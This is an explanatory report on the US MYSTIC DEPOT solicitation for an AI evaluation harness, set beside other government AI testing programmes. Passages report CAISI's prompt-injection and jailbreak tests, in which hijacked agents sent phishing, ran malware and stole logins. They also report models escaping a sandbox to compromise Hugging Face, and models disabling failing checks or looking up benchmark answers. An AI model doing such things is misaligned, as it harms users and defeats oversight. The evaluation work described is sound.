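# MYSTIC DEPOT: the AI evaluation harness and benchmarks sought by the US Department of War and ODNI

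## What the Department of War and ODNI asked industry to build

MYSTIC DEPOT is a US government project to acquire software and methods for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that the military and intelligence agencies may use. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, published the solicitation on 11 March 2026 and accepted responses until 24 March. The request comes from the Department of War and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

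The Trump administration authorised "Department of War" as a secondary name for the Department of Defense, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*. DIU's contracting rules treat the two names as interchangeable. Older documents use "Department of Defense".

DIU usually works as a broker. The Secretary of Defense set it up in April 2015 to reach commercial technology companies, particularly Silicon Valley start-ups, according to the Government Accountability Office audit *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). A partner elsewhere in the department brings DIU a problem. DIU checks that a commercial market exists for solutions, writes the problem up for industry and runs the competition. The partner normally pays for the prototype. Partners supplied more than 90 percent of the roughly $1.7 billion committed to DIU prototypes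 from fiscal year 2016 through 2023.

DIU said it sought MYSTIC DEPOT because AI is developing quickly. The government needs to continuously assess new models, as companies release them, against tests that reflect its own missions. At the same time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, were pressing the department to adopt AI faster for both warfighting and office work.

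Most of what the public knows about the notice comes from three press accounts that quote or summarise it: DefenseScoop's, Michael Peck's in Military Times, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The accounts agree where they overlap.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and scaffolds

The notice's main request is for “an evaluation harness and government-specific benchmarks”. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An evaluation harness is the software that connects to an AI system, gives it the tasks, records and scores what it does, and reports the result. Scaffolds also matter to almost everything in the quoted text, though the term does not appear there. A scaffold is the software around a model (instructions, tools, memory, retry rules) that turns the model into a working system.

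If an AI evaluation were a school exam, the benchmark would be the question paper and its marking key. The harness would be the exam hall and its staff, who hand out the paper, time the exam, collect and mark the scripts, and post the results. The model would be the candidate, and the scaffold would be whatever the candidate may bring in or do, such as using a calculator or attempting a question twice. The mark depends on both the candidate and the calculator, so two schools that set the same paper under different calculator rules cannot simply compare their marks.

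DIU asked for a way to assess “any AI system”, which covers more than language models alone. One company might offer a bare language model and another an agent, which is a model with added software (a scaffold) that lets it act over many steps, such as searching files and running programs. The harness has to handle both, since ExecutiveGov's summary lists agentic evaluations among the things it should support. It also has to be vendor-agnostic, meaning it can test any company's system on the same terms. Peck quotes the condition as “no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors”.

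### The harness

DIU described the harness as an “integrated infrastructure of an execution environment, tooling, and methodology”, so the request covers working practices as well as code. DefenseScoop names five components:

- a model interface, which connects the harness to the system under test;
- an execution engine, which runs the tasks;
- a measurement and scoring system;
- an output and reporting layer;
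- a continuous monitoring and analytics capability, which automates the intake and evaluation of models.

The reports should be easy for decision makers to understand and act on. They are presumably written for people who choose and buy systems and may never have run a benchmark.

The harness has to work on unclassified networks, in classified cloud services and in air-gapped environments, which have no physical connection to outside networks. Most companies sell access to their best models over the internet, which an air-gapped harness cannot reach. To be tested there, a model has to run inside the air-gapped environment too.

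Several of the requested features go beyond giving a system tasks and marking the answers. DIU wants to simulate communications that are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited, which the military calls DDIL, “in a controlled, reproducible environment” to see how well AI systems hold up. It also wants automated red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Peck explains this as a check on whether an enemy's AI could hijack or confuse a friendly model, but DIU's wording is broader and covers “adversarial prompts and attack patterns” from any source.

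DIU's notice also calls for interfaces through which subject experts can assess workload, usability and mission performance when people work alone, when AI works alone and when the two work together. The stated aim is to learn whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone. Testing people as well as software makes the harness more demanding to run, since people tire, learn and must be paid.

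The government intends to use the harness “across multiple programs”, which the press accounts do not name, and DIU told bidders to design for “broad applicability rather than single-program optimization”. This helps explain why the request has two parts. The same harness can serve many programs, because connecting to a system, running tasks and recording results are much the same for summarising intelligence reports as for ordering spare parts, but the benchmarks have to be specific because what counts as a good answer differs between missions.

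### The method for writing benchmarks

DIU asked for a benchmarking methodology that works across unclassified, secret and top secret workflows. The table gives the elements DefenseScoop lists, with explanations drawing on the summaries by Peck and ExecutiveGov.

| Element | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Requirements elicitation | Identifying which capabilities matter for a given mission |
| Task decomposition | Breaking a complex capability into smaller tasks that evaluators can measure |
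| Input design | Creating realistic scenarios for the AI system to work on |
| Scoring criteria | Stating clearly how evaluators will mark the results |
| Baseline establishment | Setting fair reference scores, using open models, against which to read other scores |
| Validation | Showing that the benchmark is valid and reliable and can tell different levels of performance apart |
| Maintenance | Adapting the benchmark as requirements and AI models change |
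| Gaming resistance | Making it hard to score well without having the ability in question |

The baselines use open models, which anyone may download and run. These models suit the purpose because the government can keep a copy and rerun it years later, on any network, without asking a supplier.

ExecutiveGov adds that training materials must come with the method, which implies that government staff would learn to write benchmarks themselves. This matters for classified work because a realistic test of top secret analysis will probably contain top secret material. A contractor's engineers may not have clearance to read that material, but they can still teach the method to people who do.

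On paper, the government defines the criteria and contractors supply the software and the method. But in the notice, the government requests "government-specific benchmarks" as well as a way of making them, so contractors may also have to deliver some finished tests. The press accounts do not specify how many or for which missions. A contractor who designs the procedure for drawing out requirements, setting baselines and deciding what a good score looks like will also have some influence over the criteria, even if an official approves every one. None of the three accounts mentions a rule to stop a company that sells AI models from bidding to build the test. Without such a rule, fair treatment of suppliers would depend on the design of the harness and on government oversight of it.

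### How a company gets from a short brief to a contract

DIU is running MYSTIC DEPOT through a commercial solutions opening (CSO), a fast competitive procedure. The agency publishes an “area of interest”, which describes a need, and companies respond with short proposals for meeting it. In an ordinary procurement, the agency would specify the product it wants. Burkhart, McAdams and Beard (2026), in *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings*, trace the procedure to a law that Congress passed for DIU in 2016. They also report that in November 2025 Hegseth made CSOs and similar streamlined procedures the preferred way of buying commercial products.

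The process ends in a contract called an other transaction agreement, which is often for a prototype and is exempt from most federal procurement rules. The exemption is meant to attract companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon, for example because they do not keep the special cost accounts that traditional defence contracts can require.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) sets out its current rules in *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026). They took effect on 13 March, two days after MYSTIC DEPOT opened, and replaced a 2020 text. A company goes through the following steps.

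A company first sends a solution brief, ideally no longer than five pages or fifteen slides, that explains the technology and shows that the company is viable. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) judges each brief on its relevance to the problem, technical merit and novelty. It does not rank the briefs against each other, so several companies can go forward. Everything a company submits must be unclassified, so bidders have to explain how they would test AI on top secret work without referring to any of that work. Under its standard terms, DIU undertakes to answer within 30 days if it wants to hear more. These terms appear, for example, in DIU's *Autonomous Low Profile Vessel (ALPV)*, a solicitation from the same weeks for an unrelated cargo boat.

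Companies that pass may then be invited to pitch, in person or by video. At this stage they give a rough price and schedule and declare any restrictions on the government's use of their intellectual property. Those restrictions could matter as much as the price for a harness that many programs would share, because an agency that may not inspect or change the scoring code has to rely on the supplier's description of what it does.

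The third step is a full written proposal, again by invitation, with a statement of the work, a detailed schedule and a total price. The two sides negotiate terms based on the proposal. The invitation does not guarantee an award, and the government can cancel the invitation at any point before making one.

A successful proposal leads to a prototype agreement, which should generally last no more than 24 months. The rules define "prototype" broadly enough to include a pilot of an existing commercial product. Burkhart and colleagues explain that the law requires the company to pay a third of the cost unless one of several exceptions applies. The most important exception is for projects in which a "nontraditional defense contractor" plays a significant part. That term covers any firm that has gone at least a year without a defence contract subject to full federal cost accounting standards. Even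 a very large software company can qualify, because the definition doesn't depend on size.

The last step, production, is optional. If the responsible officials determine in writing that the prototype succeeded, the government can award a production contract to the same company without another competition. Officials can also move one finished piece into production while work on the rest continues, so a working harness could enter service while the benchmark method was still in development. Under DIU's standard terms, a follow-on contract may be much larger than the prototype agreement and open to many organisations in the department. The prototype competition could therefore decide who supplies AI testing software to a large part of the US military.

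A recent change in the law that lets agencies skip the prototype and go straight from a CSO to a production agreement probably does not help here. Burkhart and colleagues present the change as a major expansion, but it amended section 3458 of title 10 of the US Code, whereas DIU's CSO is based on section 4022 and, under its rules, results in prototype projects.

### Timing and present status

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) tells companies in *Find the Right Path to Working With DIU* that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days. But GAO found that 85 percent of the awards DIU made from fiscal year 2016 through 2023 missed the 90-day goal, with an average of about 172 days. DIU officials told GAO that they regarded the goal as an ideal and did not expect to reach it in the near term.

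Counting from the 24 March deadline, a MYSTIC DEPOT award would have come between late May and late June 2026 at the advertised pace, or around 12 September at the historical average. Prototypes usually take 12 to 24 months after the award, so even on the faster schedule, a prototype completed before late May 2027 would be early by DIU's standards. DIU reported that about half of the projects with at least one completed prototype had gone on to a production award.

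As of early December 2026, no award, named winner, budget or cancellation for MYSTIC DEPOT has become public. This is weak evidence about what has happened inside the government, because DIU does not always publish such details. When DIU bought small uncrewed boats for the Pentagon's Replicator drone initiative in 2024, GAO could report only that DIU had awarded “an unspecified number of agreements”.

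Granted AI's *DIU Open Solicitations for AI and Autonomy*, a page on a commercial grant-search site, gives a range of $500,000 to $20 million for awards under DIU solicitations in general. The page also mentions MYSTIC DEPOT but describes it as a different program, so the range is not an estimate for MYSTIC DEPOT. As a rough guide to scale from past spending, the 450 prototype agreements in GAO's count averaged a little under $4 million each, and Harmonious Rook, an AI project to detect interference with satellite navigation, had cost $8.3 million across four agreements by the end of fiscal year 2023.

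Under DIU's rules, a pitch stays valid for 180 days. If the government has not found the resources to proceed by then, the company loses its eligibility under that area of interest. Any company that pitched before early June 2026 must by now have moved on to the proposal stage or dropped out. Since DIU aims to contact promising bidders within a month, most MYSTIC DEPOT pitches probably took place in the spring. If so, by December the project had either reached full proposals, and perhaps contracts, or stalled because it lacked a suitable bid or money.

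## Other US government testing of AI

The Pentagon had attempted to build an evaluation harness before MYSTIC DEPOT. When DIU published its notice in March 2026, several US agencies were already testing AI models or asking companies how to do it. They had made more progress on testing image recognition than on testing language models. As far as public documents show, no agency had a single harness that worked on both open and classified networks and could test language models and agents on government tasks.

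### A prototype from Virginia Tech

In September 2024, a team at Virginia Tech completed a harness study for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent testing office. An AI safety engineer told DefenseScoop that the department has since cut the office in half. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams et al., 2024) explains why AI is hard to test with the usual methods. Ordinary software gives a predictable output for a given input, but an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, and it may change after delivery as it learns from new data. DOT&E had to write test policy for such systems while the methods were still unsettled. The team expected a harness to help by letting researchers try out methods and giving testers something to learn on.

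In this design, the user supplies a trained model and a set of test data. The harness sends the model one record at a time, collects its answers, scores them with standard measures such as the error rate and shows the results on a dashboard. Users can also plug in their own scoring software. The model may stay on its owner's server and answer over a network connection, in which case the tester never sees its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). That option would suit companies that refuse to hand over their models.

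The prototype did much less than the design described. It could load one common type of model, run it on a data set and compare the predicted labels with the true ones. The team tried it on models that classify radio signals and wrote a program to generate artificial data for them.

They also used a tool named CODEX to check how well a data set covers the conditions a system will meet. In one example they generated two sets of 1.1 million signals each. The first drew on the full range of frequencies, bandwidths and noise levels, and contained every possible pairing of those conditions. The second, though just as large, drew on narrower ranges and contained only 17.5 percent of the pairings. The difference in coverage matters because, in a further experiment, a model did worse on signals unlike those in its training data.

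The team surveyed existing tests of language models and counted more than 40 benchmarks. Most checked whether an answer was factually right, and few assessed the steps needed to reach it. For summarising, for example, the team listed nine data sets or measures of accuracy and none of reasoning.

Freeman and colleagues concluded that a harness for testing models alone is “a relatively straightforward software engineering task”. They thought whole systems, which interact with people and other software, needed more research. They also acknowledged that their framework doesn't distinguish between a bare language model and a product built around one. DIU's request for a harness that can test “any AI system” covers whole systems as well as models.

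The project produced four public code repositories, containing CODEX, the radio data generator and tutorials for testers. The team recommended that the department keep developing harnesses, build private test sets for language models and set up dashboards to track how the models perform on defence tasks. MYSTIC DEPOT involves much of the same work, though it is unclear whether DIU drew on the study.

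### CDAO's test software

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's department-wide use of AI, has produced more working software. CDAO divides testing into four levels: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use that system, and the system and its users together on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. The office's *Testing and Evaluation* page has a written framework for each level. CDAO's software program, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), covers only the first level.

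JATIC began with computer vision models that classify images or locate objects in them. CDAO's slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* justify this narrow scope partly because tools for testing models can serve many missions and systems. With this scope, JATIC cannot show whether a good model makes a good system or helps its users do their jobs better.

JATIC is a collection of software libraries from several contractors, which testers can combine. One, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters images as a real sensor might, so that a tester can see how quickly recognition breaks down. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes another, DataEval, which looks for duplicates and biases in data, and for differences between the training data and data from the field. Other libraries attack a model with deceptive inputs, find mistakes in human labels, and turn test results into PowerPoint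 reports.

CDAO built the collection because programs were duplicating each other's work. *CDAO JATIC* (2024), by Kitware, the contractor that develops the Natural Robustness Toolkit, describes programs writing their own test tools with little assurance that the tools will work together. A survey in CDAO's slides similarly found that programs were paying for test resources locally but still wanted support from the department. Kitware had just received $2.2 million for a one-year second phase, a modest sum for software meant to serve the whole department, although other contractors were also working on JATIC.

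In February 2024, CDAO also began a pilot with the company Scale AI to evaluate language models intended for defence, according to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The memo calls such pilots too ad hoc and narrow. CDAO separately asked industry for ideas on testing generative AI and planned to use the answers to guide its investments, ExecutiveGov reported.

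JATIC's current status is harder to establish. CDAO's web page *Analytic Tools*, which already uses the name Department of War, describes it as an active program open to defence programs, research labs, companies and universities. Since then, President Trump has ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon has renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, announced that its existing programs would continue “uninterrupted under the new banner”. Those programs presumably include JATIC. But the office's website now names only two officials, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office has removed basic details about its priorities and structure from the site.

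### Two notices from intelligence agencies

Two intelligence agencies published requests within about two months of MYSTIC DEPOT. The first, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026), appeared on 12 January, with responses due by 19 February. TEVV covers checks on a system before and during use.

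The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wanted measures of technical performance that users, senior leaders and policy makers could also use to judge whether a system is ready and can be trusted. It asked for automated testing throughout a system's life, on networks from unclassified to top secret. Because the systems' uses range from intelligence analysis and targeting to business management, DIA wanted common standards for the whole agency with room for mission-specific tests.

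Nearly all of this reappears in MYSTIC DEPOT, which opened 20 days after DIA's deadline. The main difference is that DIA issued a request for information, which collects ideas and does not in itself lead to a contract, whereas DIU asked for solutions that it could turn into prototypes. DIA said it wanted to work with other testing projects in the Department of War and the intelligence agencies to avoid duplication. DIA would be an obvious user of MYSTIC DEPOT, since it is part of the department and one of the intelligence agencies that ODNI coordinates.

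The second notice overlaps less with MYSTIC DEPOT. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *Evaluation-Driven Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development and Delivery Support for Mission-Critical Data Workflows* (2026) came out on 16 March, five days after MYSTIC DEPOT opened. The office wanted companies that could build AI applications to speed up its analysts' work. "Evaluation-driven" usually means that developers write tests early and use the scores to decide what to change. The office would therefore need benchmarks for its analysts' tasks, and MYSTIC DEPOT's method could help it write them, but the notice's main purpose was to acquire the applications.

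### Civilian tests of commercial models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience comparing rival companies' models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). All seven are now old. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

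NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The differences in security were much larger. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material AI agents were working on, to see whether the agents would drop the user's task and follow them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to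 get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI used DeepSeek's strongest model to compare performance and its most secure one to compare security. This favored DeepSeek, but a buyer would get only one of the two. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) notes that CAISI ran copies of the models itself. The results may therefore not hold for DeepSeek's online service, which could have additional safeguards. The comparison was also politically charged from the start. The White House had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that “American AI dominates”. This does not make the scores wrong, but a losing company would have reason to examine how CAISI chose the tests.

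CAISI dealt with part of that problem in its next major DeepSeek evaluation by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it to be about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. The cost comparison had shifted in DeepSeek's favour, with V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

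To get a single estimate of the lag, CAISI combined 16 benchmarks using a method from school testing, item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a typical task GPT-5.5's odds of success were roughly 12 or 13 times V4 Pro's.

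A single score like this is useful for following a race between countries but much less useful for choosing a system. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a military office that needed only one of these abilities would learn little from the average. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one of the mathematics sets, but on the cyber benchmark V4 Pro scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

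Even scores from the same agency may not be comparable over time. Before evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI added questions to its test of how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. It warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in the first DeepSeek report. MYSTIC DEPOT would face the same difficulty, since DIU wants benchmarks that adapt as requirements and models change.

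NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program in July 2026, four months after DIU's notice. Outside organisations supply original data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data that the developers never see. Keeping the data unpublished reduces the risk of contamination, in which test material appears in a model's training data, and lets organisations have models tested on data they do not want to release.

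AITE is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, according to NIST's road map (2026). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the first tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and automate the whole process. It also plans to make AITE secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government information, which would still exclude secret and top secret work. Participation is voluntary, so a military buyer could not count on finding a particular company's model there.

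### Shared benchmarks or separate ones

The Federation of American Scientists memo and a proposal from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, both argue that the Pentagon needs a shared set of defence benchmarks. The memo proposes that CDAO keep them in a central repository, along with performance measures and lessons learned. Companies would have to take part in testing before the department awarded a contract, and government staff would take over the lead from vendors. The memo suggests adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research.

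In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that the wider research community will not fill the gap unprompted. They counted 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, and found that only about 2 percent concerned defence, mostly text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a public site for research papers, so it leaves out any classified benchmarks, but it suggests that there are few public tests of military planning.

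Jensen and Atalan propose a Defense Benchmarking Suite, which universities, nonprofits, companies and government would build together. They emphasize uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI so that researchers can measure the difference, such as decision time saved or errors avoided.

There is a good case for leaving tests to each program instead. A program office knows what its users do and which mistakes would hurt them. It also needs to be free to change its tests. One lesson CDAO drew from helping programs is that “Your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system”. A team that works with the users can correct a bad measure in weeks, but a benchmark that dozens of offices rely on is harder to change, partly because scores from before and after each change can't be compared.

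NIST has also drafted a framework, TEVV-Athlon, with four stages that organisations can use to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

But programs that write their own tests may not know how to write good ones. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) uses scenarios, including one about an AI targeting tool, to examine the department's rules for buying software. Those rules require programs to plan their tests and encourage them to automate data collection and reuse test scripts. They give less help in deciding when to accept a system whose answers vary from run to run, or one that may meet conditions unlike those in its tests. CDAO's guidance covers those decisions, so even a program that writes its own tests depends on shared guidance.

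An office that writes the test for its own system also has a conflict of interest. Staff who have spent two years on a system want it to pass, and they can make the test easier without intending to cheat. A benchmark that someone else controls offers some protection.

Suppose a supply office and an intelligence unit are considering the same language model. Both need to know whether a hidden instruction in a document can hijack it, and one careful test could serve them both. But the supply office also needs correct part numbers, and the intelligence unit needs summaries that keep the doubts expressed in the original reports. A shared score for "summarising documents" would not show whether the model can do either.

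The two sides agree on the need for specialised benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls for benchmarks specific to a region and a mission, and Jensen and Atalan want different measures for targeting, logistics, cyber defence and intelligence. Programs should probably share the harness, the method and the tests for general weaknesses, but write their own mission tasks under outside review. MYSTIC DEPOT fits this arrangement well because it combines one harness with a method for writing many benchmarks. However, the press accounts do not mention a central library of tests, and without one a program could spend months writing a test that another program already has.

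The table compares MYSTIC DEPOT with the main testing efforts. For projects that have not yet produced results, the last column lists the intended readers.

| Program | Owner | What it tests | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech harness | DOT&E (sponsor) | Classifiers in the prototype; language models in the tutorials | Whoever runs the public code |
| JATIC | CDAO | Models alone, starting with computer vision | The program or lab running the test |
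| TEVV request | DIA | AI systems across defence intelligence | Users, senior leaders and policy makers (intended) |
| Model evaluations | CAISI | Commercial models, including Chinese ones | The public |
| AITE | NIST | Submitted models, on unpublished data | The public, through a leaderboard |
| MYSTIC DEPOT | DIU, for the Department of War and ODNI | Any AI system, alone or with people | Government decision makers (intended) |

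## The parts of an evaluation harness

DIU's notice lists the five parts of the harness in the order a test item passes through them. It leaves the design to bidders, but existing harnesses divide the work similarly.

In an invented item from a test for maintenance crews, a generator is leaking fuel at the filter. The AI system gets the fault report and a tool for searching a parts catalogue and the manufacturer's notices. It has to give the number of the seal to order and explain the choice in two sentences. The catalogue lists seal F-1193, but a later notice replaced it with F-2207, so a system that checks only the catalogue will give the wrong number.

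| Part | What happens to the invented item | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| (Storage) | The item waits in the benchmark | Item 14, version 3; correct answer F-2207; marking guide for the explanation |
| Model interface | Sends the fault report to the model | Model name and version, supplier, settings, full text of the instructions |
| Execution engine | Lets the model search until it answers | Two searches and their results; 40 seconds; 3 cents; answer "F-2207" with its explanation |
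| Measurement and scoring | Checks the part number; a second model marks the explanation | Number correct; explanation passed; version of the marking model and its reasons |
| Output and reporting | Combines the result with 199 others | "Correct part: 164 of 200 (82%). In 21 of the 36 errors, the system chose a replaced part." |
| Continuous monitoring | Runs the item again on the model's next version | One search; answer "F-1193"; alert to the testers |

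### Model interface

The interface converts each test item into the format a particular model expects, sends it to the model and returns the reply. Companies that host their own models usually accept requests through an application programming interface (API), which other software can connect to. With an open model, the harness can load the weights and run the model itself. Peck describes the architecture DIU wants as "pluggable", which presumably means that adding a supplier requires only a new connector.

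Some systems have no API. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform lets staff use commercial models for unclassified work, but an official complained that it offered no API access, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A harness could not send thousands of items to GenAI.mil unless the platform's operators opened a connection. Testing the public versions of the same companies' models would be a poor substitute, because GenAI.mil uses versions tuned for government.

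Formatting errors are harder to notice. Many open models are trained with particular markers around the user's message. If the interface leaves these out, the model still replies and no error appears, but its answers may be worse.

A harness that treats all suppliers alike can use only the access that every supplier offers. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, plans a testbed for AI agents that would rely only on a system's queries and outputs. This makes rival systems easier to compare, but it rules out methods that examine a model's internal workings, even for open models, where testers could use them.

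### Execution engine

For a single question, the engine sends the item through the interface, waits, tries again if the connection drops and stores the answer. Even this can go wrong. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from HELM, Stanford University's harness, with its own reruns. On one reasoning test, the published answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the reruns produced real answers with low scores. Anyone reading only the published average would have blamed the model for a fault in running it.

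The engine has to do much more to test an agent. In the invented item, the model chooses a search, reads the result, decides what to do next and continues until it submits an answer. Other agents write files or run programs, so the engine has to confine them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, classifies isolation by which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network.

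Sandboxes can fail. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. According to Peck's summary, DIU's request includes auditing agents safely, which matters because an escape on a military network could do more damage.

Each attempt also has to start from the same conditions. If an agent leaves a note reading "order F-2207" in the sandbox, the next agent may find it and score a point without solving the task. The engine should destroy the sandbox after each attempt and build a new one from a stored copy. Testers cannot reset a live supply database this way, so they would need a replica.

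The engine logs every message, tool call and result, because the answer alone does not show how the agent reached it. An agent that guessed F-2207 would get the same mark for the part number as one that read the notice, and only the log would show the difference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have taken other shortcuts, such as searching online for benchmark answers and disabling checks that their work was failing. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, including those of the US and UK. It recommends that testers read logs, particularly of failed or odd runs, and use other models to scan the rest. People then need to check a sample of what the scanners find.

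Finally, the engine needs limits, because a stuck agent can go on spending money indefinitely. *Inspect*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's open harness, describes caps on messages, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), time and cost. One of its sample hacking tests allows 30 messages and three attempts at the answer, and limits like these affect the score.

A ten-minute time limit allows fewer steps on a slow server than on a fast one. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) includes infrastructure and constraints in its formal specification of a benchmark, alongside the data, task and metrics. By that definition, moving a harness to older hardware on a classified network changes the test unless the testers adjust the limits.

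### Measurement and scoring

The scoring system produces a mark from the answer and sometimes the log. The three main methods are an exact check by ordinary software, marking by a person, and marking by another model.

An exact check suits the part number. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same mark to the same answer. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. A strict rule would reject "F2207" for its missing hyphen. One of Inspect's looser built-in checks passes any answer that contains the correct string, so a system could pass by listing both seals. Asking for the answer alone on a labelled last line avoids much of this problem. But string matching can't be used to judge whether the explanation makes sense, and the International Network warns that testers who rely on automatic marking may be tempted to measure whatever is easiest to mark.

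People can mark the explanation, as well as longer work such as an intelligence summary. They are slow and expensive, and they need security clearance for classified work. They also disagree with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. They agreed where the rules prescribed the marks, but split between two coherent readings of the marking guide where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner.

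The third method is to give the question, the answer and a marking guide to another language model, called an LLM judge. A judge can mark thousands of explanations overnight. How closely its marks match an expert's depends heavily on the task and the model.

Researchers often report how frequently a judge and a person agree, but two markers can agree often by luck. As an illustration, suppose that an expert and a judge each pass 90 percent of answers. Marking at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

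κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two markers in the illustration agreed on 85 percent of answers, kappa would be only 0.17.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, though it matched the human choice 85 percent of the time. The paper attributes the gap to chance, but chance can explain only a small part of it. With the paper's chance rate of one third, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, while kappa appears to include them, so the judges probably did much worse on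 close calls.

The judges did better when answers were objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88, though the weakest judge scored only 0.27. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so success on one set does not guarantee success on the other. The newest judges date from spring 2026, and several of them were tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so current models may do better.

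*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing agents, would require a judge to agree with human experts at a kappa of at least 0.6 on at least 100 answers before anyone trusts it. Of the 21 judges, ten reached that level on JudgeBench but none did on MT-Bench. Testers should therefore approve a judge for a particular kind of task and check it again before using it on another.

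Studies of specialised work also have mixed results. *SecRespond* (2026) tested agents on responding to security breaches, and three judges scored them using a detailed marking guide. The judges' scores agreed closely with a security expert's, with a kappa of 0.94 when near misses received partial credit. This is the best result here, but it comes from a comparison with only one expert, and another might have marked differently.

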